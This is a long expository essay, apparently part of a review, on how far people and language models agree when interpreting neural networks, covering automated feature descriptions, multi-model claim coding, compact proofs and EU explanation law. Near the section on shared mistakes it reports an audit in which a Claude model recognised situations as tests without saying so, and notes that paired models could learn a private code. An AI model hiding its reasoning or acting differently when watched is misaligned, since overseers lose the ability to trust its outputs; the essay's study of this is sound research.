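Effect sizes varied more than the conclusions did. Only 34% of the new estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% were within 0.20.

All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each analyst had had the same 74% chance of agreeing on every claim, all five would have agreed on only about 22% of claims (0.74⁵). So disagreement was concentrated in some claims, much as fingerprint examiners were inconsistent mainly about difficult prints. The analysts had access to the original papers, which may have pulled their answers towards the published ones, though some may have wanted to find something new.

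Lack of expertise doesn't seem to explain these differences. Aczel and colleagues found no clear link between analysts' self-rated statistical expertise and whether they reached the original conclusion. But *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* cites an analysis of the red-card study in which teams got more similar results when their peers had more confidence in them.

### How far the comparison carries

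Most participants in interpretability experiments had much less freedom than these teams. The workers who described neurons saw fifteen preselected images, while the red-card analysts chose which variables and statistical methods to use. The many-analyst studies are therefore poor evidence of how much two annotators will differ. They are more relevant to research groups that choose their own methods for studying a network, such as the teams in the blind audit and those that found different algorithms for combining rearrangements.

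Researchers who study networks can also change one word of a language model's prompt, leave everything else the same and compare the outputs. The red-card analysts could not run an equivalent experiment, because nobody can replay a football season with one player's skin colour changed. They had to decide which other differences between players to adjust for, and the data alone didn't show which decision was right.

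Results from Aczel and colleagues suggest that this kind of control reduces disagreement. All the analysts upheld the original conclusion for nearly half of the claims from experiments, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies. At least one analyst dissented on each of the other experimental claims, but the analysts could use only the data they were given, whereas two people who disagree about a network can run the experiment that would settle it.

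Interpretability researchers still have to choose which experiment to run. Suppose a neuron's activity is 5 for every input, and the next layer subtracts 5 from it. One team sets the activity to zero, sees the network's answers go wrong and concludes that the neuron is important. Another team sets it to its average value, 5, sees no change and concludes that the neuron is unimportant. Repeating either test will give the same result, so the teams can resolve their disagreement only by comparing methods. The comparison would show that the network depends on the constant value but doesn't use the neuron to tell inputs apart.

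More experiments won't help with an unclear question either. If one team studies what activates a neuron, another studies what it contributes to the output, and neither has noticed the difference, more data may only make each team more confident in its own answer.

Experiments that are quick and easy to run also make it easier to try many settings and report only the most appealing result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns of this with AI agents that analyse data, since they can quickly and easily produce large numbers of defensible analyses. But this also makes it practical to publish the results from every setting, so that readers can see how much an interpretation depends on the choice of setting.

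## Agreement when AI systems do the interpreting

A large model can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand, so language models now write most of the descriptions. Software doesn't get tired, and researchers can rerun it with exactly the same settings. Readers can still disagree, though, because someone has to choose the settings, the examples and the language model, and the results often depend on those choices.

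### From activity to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) established the basic procedure. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only this description to predict the neuron's activity at each token of a passage. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

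Most descriptions scored poorly. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons (about 0.3%) had a description that scored at least 0.8, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. Even a high score was limited evidence, because it mainly reflected the neuron's strongest responses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons responded to all the texts that fitted their descriptions and to no others, and found high error rates even for the most confident descriptions.

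Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough to describe a million features for about $200. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe each feature from forty short passages, then scored the descriptions in several ways. In detection, a language model uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the words marked in each passage are the ones that activate the feature. The two tests catch different mistakes. If a feature responds to plural nouns and all its examples come from political news, the description "politics" could do well on detection but should fail on fuzzing.

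By then, the machine-written descriptions scored about as well as human ones. Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for the older simulation method and 0.59 for detection.

The choice of examples affected what the model wrote. Descriptions based only on a feature's strongest examples were precise but missed its weaker responses, while those based on its whole range were often too broad. Researchers now often combine both kinds of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range. In that paper, two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, each write descriptions and test the other's.

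### Running the procedure again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features of two language models repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They used the intraclass correlation to measure whether the same features kept getting high scores. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for the larger Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Detection | Simulation | Fuzzing |
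|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model writing the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection scores stayed fairly consistent when a different model wrote the descriptions, which is the closest equivalent to asking a different person. They were much less consistent when the same model saw a different random sample of examples from the same texts. For detection and simulation, the ten best features with one sample overlapped with the ten best with another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

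Two common checks would not have revealed this, because average scores changed little between conditions and the descriptions stayed similar in meaning, at least according to automatic measures of text similarity. So the software may have been giving much the same interpretation each time but a different score. Some of the correlations may also be low because the features were about equally clear. In either case, a researcher would have trouble using the scores to pick out the clearest features.

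Averaging over several draws would help with detection. If one draw has reliability r, the average of k draws has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.18, 14 draws are enough to reach a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good. With r at 0.07, the number rises to 40, which is feasible for software but would be very expensive with human readers. For simulation, r is about zero, so no number of draws would be enough.

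Fuzzing scores matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' study, but in van der Ben and colleagues' study, just rewording a description changed them a lot. Both results may be correct, because the two studies used different features and models. Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash for all the scoring, so their results don't show how much the choice of scoring model matters.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders trained on the same activity can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers. If two teams each train their own autoencoder, they may publish different lists because they are describing different features.

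### Comparing a language model with people

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5-mini could stand in for human readers. Three people each studied 30 features of a language model. For each feature, they read passages that activated it, described the pattern in a sentence, and predicted which of fifteen new passages would activate it. Each person made 450 predictions, and on average 97.3% of them matched GPT-5-mini's. But the feature scores based on people's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74 with those based on GPT-5-mini's.

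The same answers can produce both a 97.3% match rate and a correlation of 0.74. A feature's score is the share of its fifteen predictions that are correct, and the average was about 0.92, or roughly 14 out of 15. A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 mismatches in 450 predictions. In each mismatch, one reader is right and the other is wrong, which moves their scores for that feature one point apart. If the 12 mismatches fall on different features and favour each reader equally often, the correlation would be 0.74 with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points out of fifteen, and 0.98 with a standard deviation of 3 points. The 0.74 therefore probably reflects how little the features differed in difficulty.

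The three people disagreed with GPT-5-mini on about 10, 15 and 11 passages. If they all judged the same passages, any two of them differed on at most 26, so they agreed with each other at least 94% of the time, even though each had written their own descriptions.

But the task was fairly easy. In the paper's printed example, a feature for round shapes, nine of the fifteen test passages contain neither "round" nor "circular". Only one of the fifteen seems to need much thought, because it mentions the eleventh round of a competition. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Human readers might agree less often on those.

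Researchers can also use a fixed rule instead of an interpreter. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses a model's weights to find the tokens that each feature promotes most. Its rule accepts a feature if these tokens have similar spellings, the model represents them similarly, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of them. For example, the rule accepts a feature that promotes "trusted", "Trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". Everyone who applies the rule gets the same answer and can see which criterion a rejected feature failed.

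To check the rule, Liu and Deng showed Llama-3-70B-Instruct five of each feature's tokens and asked whether the tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed with the rule about 92% of the time, and the average kappa was 0.83. But the sample contained only features that passed all three criteria or failed all three. In normal use, the rule also rejects borderline features, which pass one or two. Suppose half of all features are borderline, a quarter pass all three criteria and a quarter fail all three. If Llama accepted half of the borderline features and did as well as before on the rest, kappa would fall to about 0.42.

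### Seven models with one codebook

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) had seven language models classify 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. For each claim, the models classified the kind of evidence the researchers' method provides and the kind the claim's wording requires. The codebook has three levels of evidence: a correlation, the effect of an intervention, and what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a probe that detects sentiment in a model's activity provides only a correlation, but under the codebook, the claim that the model "encodes" sentiment requires evidence at the third level.

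All seven models received the same codebook, worked examples and paper texts. Before seeing the results, the researchers set a target of more than 0.6 for Krippendorff's alpha on both classifications.

| What the models judged | Alpha | Claims on which all seven agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the method provides | 0.66 | 69.9% |
| Evidence the wording requires | 0.56 | 34.4% |
| Their own confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.11 | 5.9% |

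Only the judgements of methods met the target. The codebook lists which methods belong at which level, so these judgements took little interpretation. Wording is harder to judge, because "the circuit" may mean the only circuit that performs the task or just the one the researchers found. Human experts had similar trouble when the boundaries between categories were unclear.

The models also differed in strictness, as people do. DeepSeek V3 labeled 34.4% of the claims as going beyond their evidence, while Mistral Large labeled 65.6% that way. A researcher who used only one model could have reported that about a third or about two-thirds of the claims were overstated, depending on the model.

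Even a single model gave different results in different set-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 41.9% of the claims when it worked from a fixed prompt, and 53.5% in an earlier interactive session with search tools and human oversight. The tools and the human involvement may account for the difference, so this isn't a clean retest. But it shows that anyone trying to reproduce the result would need to know the set-up as well as the model.

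### When readers share their mistakes

Joshi and colleagues call the agreement between their models a "consistency check, not a validity guarantee", because all seven learned from text that includes interpretability papers. This shared text could lead the models to make the same mistakes, in which case higher agreement can be weaker evidence that they are right. If two readers are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, and those shared answers are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68). If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every question but are still right only 80% of the time.

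The seven-model study contains slight evidence of this. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic, agreed with each other more than any other pair did. Their weighted kappa for the wording of claims was 0.71, compared with 0.37 to 0.68 for the other pairs. This is only one pair, and the two models may have agreed because they were both right. Still, it is a reason to count two models from one developer as less than two independent readers, and to be cautious about treating consensus among AI descriptions as a sign of quality, the way Kim and colleagues' software does.

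People share mistakes too, as the workers who chose "taxis" did. An AI system's blind spot does more damage, because a model that overlooks grammar may do so across millions of features, but the blind spot is also easier to investigate. Researchers can test the model on invented features whose meaning they know, see what it misses, change the prompt and run everything again, which they can't do with the workers who labelled neurons for an older study.

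Checking answers against the network gives some protection against shared mistakes. In detection, for example, the scoring model's predictions have to match the feature's real activity, so a wrong description shouldn't score well just because two language models agree on it. The seven-model study had no such check, and neither did Llama's judgements of token lists. Even with the check, a description could score well but mislead human readers, because one language model may interpret another's phrase in a way that a person wouldn't.

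This risk is greatest when the writer and the tester learn together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to turn the original model's internal activity into text and the other to reconstruct the activity from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward faithful or easily understood descriptions, so the two copies could in principle come to use ordinary words as a private code.

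The descriptions were readable and became more informative during training. Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model took a situation to be a test but didn't mention this in its output. The researchers checked such findings with other interpretability techniques and by varying the prompts. Those checks are better evidence than a second language model's opinion of the same text, because they test the model under study.

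Anthropic has since relied more on such tools. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may reveal fewer problems. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support Anthropic's production monitors, but the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

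## What follows for a standard of explanation

Different people, or one person on different days, often interpret the same model differently. Some conclude from this that no standard for explaining a model can be objective.

The conclusion needs another premise, that a standard is objective only if everyone it concerns would interpret the model the same way. Ordinary standards can be objective without such agreement. People in an office may disagree about whether it is warm, but anyone with a thermometer can check whether it is at least 18 degrees. The choice of 18 rests on a judgement about comfort, and others might argue for 20, but once it is made, the result doesn't depend on how warm the inspector feels.

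A standard can compare an explanation with the model, test what readers can do with it, measure how far they agree, or specify who has to understand it. The missing premise would hold if a standard measured only whether an explanation satisfied whoever read it. The four kinds of standard above allow for differences between readers, but a bad explanation can still meet any one of them.

### Checking the explanation against the model

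Intervention tests need no human reader. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They interpret the network as giving more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30, the 31 gets about 77% of the attention the two receive.

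If this is right, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. To test that, the researchers zeroed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position. Average accuracy was 99.92% before the change and 99.93% after. Someone who says that the network "looks for the biggest number" and someone who says that "attention grows exponentially with size" would both have predicted this, so the difference in wording doesn't change the prediction.

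An intervention test can be too easy, as when thousands of explanations of the XOR network passed. The result can also depend on the value researchers substitute for a neuron's activity, and they usually test only a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the sampling problem with software that can prove facts about neural networks. The paper finds circuits in image-processing models that provably match the full model across a continuous range of inputs.

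Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to test their account of how networks combine rearrangements. Such proofs turn an interpretation into a guarantee about the whole model. For the number-reading network, a compact proof has to take less computation than running all 64⁴ (16,777,216) sequences. The network takes an attention-weighted average of what it copies, so Gross and colleagues could skip most sequences of four different numbers. For example, if the network is right on (12, 12, 50, 7), (30, 30, 50, 7) and the other simplified versions of this kind, it must also be right on (12, 30, 50, 7).

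| Method of proof | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Arithmetic operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million |

A proof must allow for the worst case wherever an explanation leaves something out, so a vague or false explanation tends to give a weak guarantee, however persuasive it sounds. Some of the shorter proofs assumed that how strongly a number attracts attention depends only on its size. Even among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy was higher for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

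A weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, though. Two of the proofs simplified the same part of the network but used different methods to bound the resulting error. One guaranteed 63.3% accuracy and the other 0.0003%. Small errors in successive steps are a particular problem because a proof has to allow for them all adding up, even if they rarely do. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which tried to find features better suited to such proofs, says the main obstacle for larger models is that researchers have had to write the proofs by hand.

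The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on number-reading networks, thinks proof is too strict a requirement for large models. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a looser kind of explanation, which treats parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Mathematicians reason similarly when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved.

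To score such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of seeing a fair coin land the way someone called it. ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. Its AND, OR and NOT gates look randomly chosen, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

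| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact negation of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is complete, because either a statement or its negation is always true, and one true input is enough for the final gate. It takes 1 bit for the OR gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates, and 7 for the matching of ANDs with ORs. Two people could word it very differently, but they would need the same 23 yes-or-no facts.

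Choosing what to count as random still takes some judgement. Specifying the OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR were the only options and equally likely. If four kinds of gate had been equally likely, each gate would take 2 bits and the full explanation would take 31 bits. That is still far below 256, but when two explanations have similar scores, the starting assumptions could determine which one scores better.

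The standard is also very demanding. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks. The largest one the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, or adjustable numbers. Another, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out roughly what five of its sixteen neurons do, then extended the idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. They consider their explanation of the trained network incomplete because they can't yet use it to calculate how accurate the network should be. Many readers would accept it as a good partial explanation.

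An explanation could meet any of these standards without anyone understanding it, and ARC accepts this. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because an algorithm will read it. The aim is to estimate how often a model would do something rare and dangerous, which would be very useful for safety but wouldn't make the model interpretable to a person. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Finding its probability by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about these conditions can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

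### Testing what readers can do

If people are supposed to use an explanation, the obvious test is whether they can. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- *Application-grounded*: real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.
- *Human-grounded*: people, often without special training, do a simplified version of the task.
- *Functionally-grounded*: nobody takes part, and researchers measure a stand-in for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses.

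Testing explanations on real tasks gives the strongest evidence but takes up experts' time. Proxy measures take less time, but they are useful only if earlier experiments with people have shown that they track understanding. Since fewer than 1% of papers on explainability include a study with human participants, many of the proxies in use probably lack that support.

Even human-grounded tasks don't all test performance. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three examples. One asks people which of two explanations is better, which mainly measures plausibility. The other two are prediction tests. In forward simulation, a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would need to change for the model to give a different one.

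A small invented example shows how such a test handles differences in wording. An email filter flags a message if it contains a link and the sender isn't among the user's contacts. Three people see the same explanation of the filter and sum it up as follows:

- Ana: "It flags links from strangers."
- Ben: "It lets through anything from my contacts and anything without a link."
- Chloe: "It flags advertising."

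They then predict what the filter will do with four new messages.

| Message | Filter | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's link to a shoe sale | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| A stranger's link to a map | Flags | Flags | Flags | Passes |
| A stranger's advert without a link | Passes | Passes | Passes | Flags |
| A stranger's advert with a link | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |

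Ana describes what the filter blocks, and Ben describes what it lets through. Software that compares wording might count their answers as a disagreement, but their predictions are identical and all correct. Chloe's summary sounds just as sensible but leads to only one correct prediction. If the test had included only the last message, all three would have passed, so test designers need to include cases where likely interpretations lead to different predictions.

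Readers may also succeed without help from the explanation. If people who have seen no explanation can predict 80% of a filter's decisions because they know what spam looks like, a score of 82% with one suggests that it added little. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that sees no explanation. For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with how much people improve when given explanations written by humans.

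A performance standard doesn't require all readers to do equally well. An average of 80% could mean that everyone got eight questions out of ten right, or that half got all ten and the rest got six. A standard can make this variation between readers part of the result by requiring, say, that nine readers in ten get at least eight right.

Predicting a model's outputs well can't show that someone understands how it works inside, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. This doesn't matter for someone who just wants to use an email filter, but an engineer who needs to repair the filter should take a different test, such as predicting what happens when a particular part is switched off.

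### Measuring agreement between readers

Agreement matters in its own right when several people have to act on one explanation. If two inspectors read the same account of a medical system and one orders the system withdrawn while the other approves it, the hospital has a problem whichever inspector is right.

To measure agreement fairly, researchers should have raters work separately, without knowing which method produced each explanation. Raters should look at the evidence before they see anyone else's description of it, as Kim and colleagues recommended after one of their experts reversed three verdicts. Researchers should then publish Krippendorff's alpha with the full table of ratings. Krippendorff's usual advice is to rely on data only if alpha is at least 0.8, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. By that rule, agreement among the seven language models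 that classified claims from interpretability papers fell short on both classifications.

*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) makes shared understanding one of five tiers in TRUST, a framework for grading interpretation methods. At the second tier, independent experts review a method's results, ideally blind and with negative controls, which are deliberately poor or random results mixed in with the real ones. The third tier requires a method to give everyone involved a stable and unambiguous understanding. Similar inputs should lead to similar explanations, and the wording should mean the same thing to everyone. "Bias", for example, means a systematic error to a statistician but may suggest discrimination to a regulator. If these different meanings lead two people to disagree about whether a model is biased, they need a shared definition rather than more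 evidence.

The study in which nine people rated explanations of a face-generating network had no negative controls. By contrast, in a study of heart disease that Sanchez and Yu describe, biologists reviewed possible gene interactions without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly and which were random or from the middle of the ranking. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five interactions the method had suggested.

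The framework is less convincing as a measure of agreement. Sanchez and Yu give their top grade for shared understanding to iterative random forests, the method behind the heart study. They argue that its results are stable from run to run and that biologists can read its simple logical rules without ambiguity, but they give no measurement of how similarly biologists interpret those rules. Yu helped develop all four methods that the paper grades, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the grading.

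People can also agree on a wrong explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical neuron in a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose between the masculine and feminine words for "doctor". In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active for all of them and leads the model to choose a masculine word. Ten people who looked at these examples might all write "doctor" and reach an alpha of 1. If the neuron actually responds to men, all ten are wrong.

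The mistake would matter because a neuron that makes the translation masculine whenever it detects a doctor would be evidence of bias, but one that does so whenever it detects a man would not. A sentence about a male teacher would settle which one the neuron detects, since "doctor" is the wrong interpretation if the neuron is active.

Lee and colleagues argue that researchers should make only claims about a model that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They call an interpretation reproducible if it holds up across repeated runs and on inputs unlike the training data. They expect different interpretations that are robust in this way to share some findings. Agreement is therefore a likely result of correct interpretation, but only weak evidence of it. They judged that none of the four families of methods they assessed meets all three criteria. Sparse autoencoders failed on reproducibility,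 and displays of a model's attention met none of the criteria.

Someone setting a standard can catch shared mistakes by testing interpretations for faithfulness as well as measuring agreement. Using both also helps explain disagreements. If raters disagree and only one of them predicts the neuron's behaviour, that rater's interpretation is the best available. If they word things differently but predict equally well on a demanding test, the disagreement may be only verbal. If they agree but their predictions fail, they share a mistake that more ratings of the same kind could not have revealed.

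### Specifying who has to understand

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI in 2021. The "meaningful" principle requires that an explanation be understandable to its intended recipients. NIST acknowledged that the explanations people need vary between groups, within a group, and as a person gains experience. A separate accuracy principle requires an explanation to reflect how the system actually reached its output, which rules out explanations that are easy to understand but false.

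The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a similar idea in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

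The EU's AI Act requires different information for different recipients. Under Article 13, the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, must ensure that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 86, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

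The two articles have different start dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the part of the Act that contains Article 13 will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* doesn't postpone, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so it isn't clear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027.

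The Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards, which are late. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Courts have long had to apply one test to people who differ. English courts decide whether someone was negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done. EU courts decide whether a label is misleading by asking how an average consumer, reasonably well informed and observant, would understand it. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency* (2014), a company that had lost a public contract complained that the tender documents were unclear. The UK Supreme Court asked whether a reasonably well-informed and normally diligent bidder would have understood them, and held that the answer didn't depend on evidence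 of how the actual bidders had read them.

A standard for explanations can use a hypothetical recipient in the same way, specifying what this person knows, how much time they have and what they need to do with the explanation. Whether this person could understand a given explanation then has one answer, even though real recipients vary.

This approach can fail because whoever imagines the recipient may be wrong about how people read. Schuff and colleagues found that readers of a highlighted sentence rate longer words as more important, which few judges would guess. It is safer to use the notional recipient to define the audience and then test the explanation on real people who fit the description. A single notional recipient can also leave out people who are far from average, such as those reading in a second language. EU consumer law partly deals with this by using the average member of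 a vulnerable group as the standard when a trader targets that group.

### One refused loan

Suppose that a bank's model scores applicants with this formula, in which income and debts are in thousands of euros:

score = 2 × income + 5 × years in current job − 3 × debts

The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 70. An applicant with an income of €40,000, two years in the job and debts of €10,000 scores 80 + 10 − 30 = 60. The bank writes, "We refused your application because your debts are too high for your income."

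An auditor can check this against the model without asking anyone to read the letter. Reducing the debts to €6,000 raises the score to 72, so debt did make a difference. But increasing the time in the job to four years raises the score to 70, which is also enough, and the bank didn't mention that. The auditor can also prove that nobody who earns at least €35,000 and has no debts can be refused, because their income alone gives them 70 points and time in a job never lowers the score. A regulator might value that guarantee, but it doesn't help this applicant.

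The applicant might want to know whether paying off €2,000 would be enough. It wouldn't, because the score would rise only to 66, but nobody could work that out from the letter. Most people could have worked it out if the bank had written, "We would have approved your application if your debts had been €3,400 lower." A prediction test would distinguish the two letters even if applicants found them equally satisfying.

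To measure agreement, the bank could ask several applicants and loan officers separately what the first letter means. Some might assume that "debts" includes a mortgage and others that it doesn't. The bank could fix that by defining the word. They might also all wrongly conclude that debt and income were the only things that counted.

The right explanation also depends on the recipient. The formula would suit the auditor, but after the Court's ruling, sending it to the applicant might not satisfy their rights, at least if it were as complex as real formulas usually are. The second letter is much closer to what the Court suggested.

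| Standard | What it would check about the refusal | Whom it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the model | Whether the decision changes as the bank's account implies | Auditors and engineers |
| Performance | Whether applicants can tell which changes would lead to approval | Applicants who want to try again |
| Agreement | Whether different readers take the letter to mean the same thing | Organisations whose staff must act consistently |
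| Audience | Whether an ordinary applicant could understand the letter | Courts and regulators |

The best letter for someone who wants to reapply may not help someone who wants to contest the decision. Sanchez and Yu treat the ability to contest a decision as one of the main reasons for having explanations. Suppose the applicant changed jobs after caring for a sick parent and thinks it unfair to lose points for that. The second letter is accurate, easy to understand and useful for planning, but the applicant can't tell from it that time in the job counted. To contest the decision, the applicant would need a letter that listed all three inputs.
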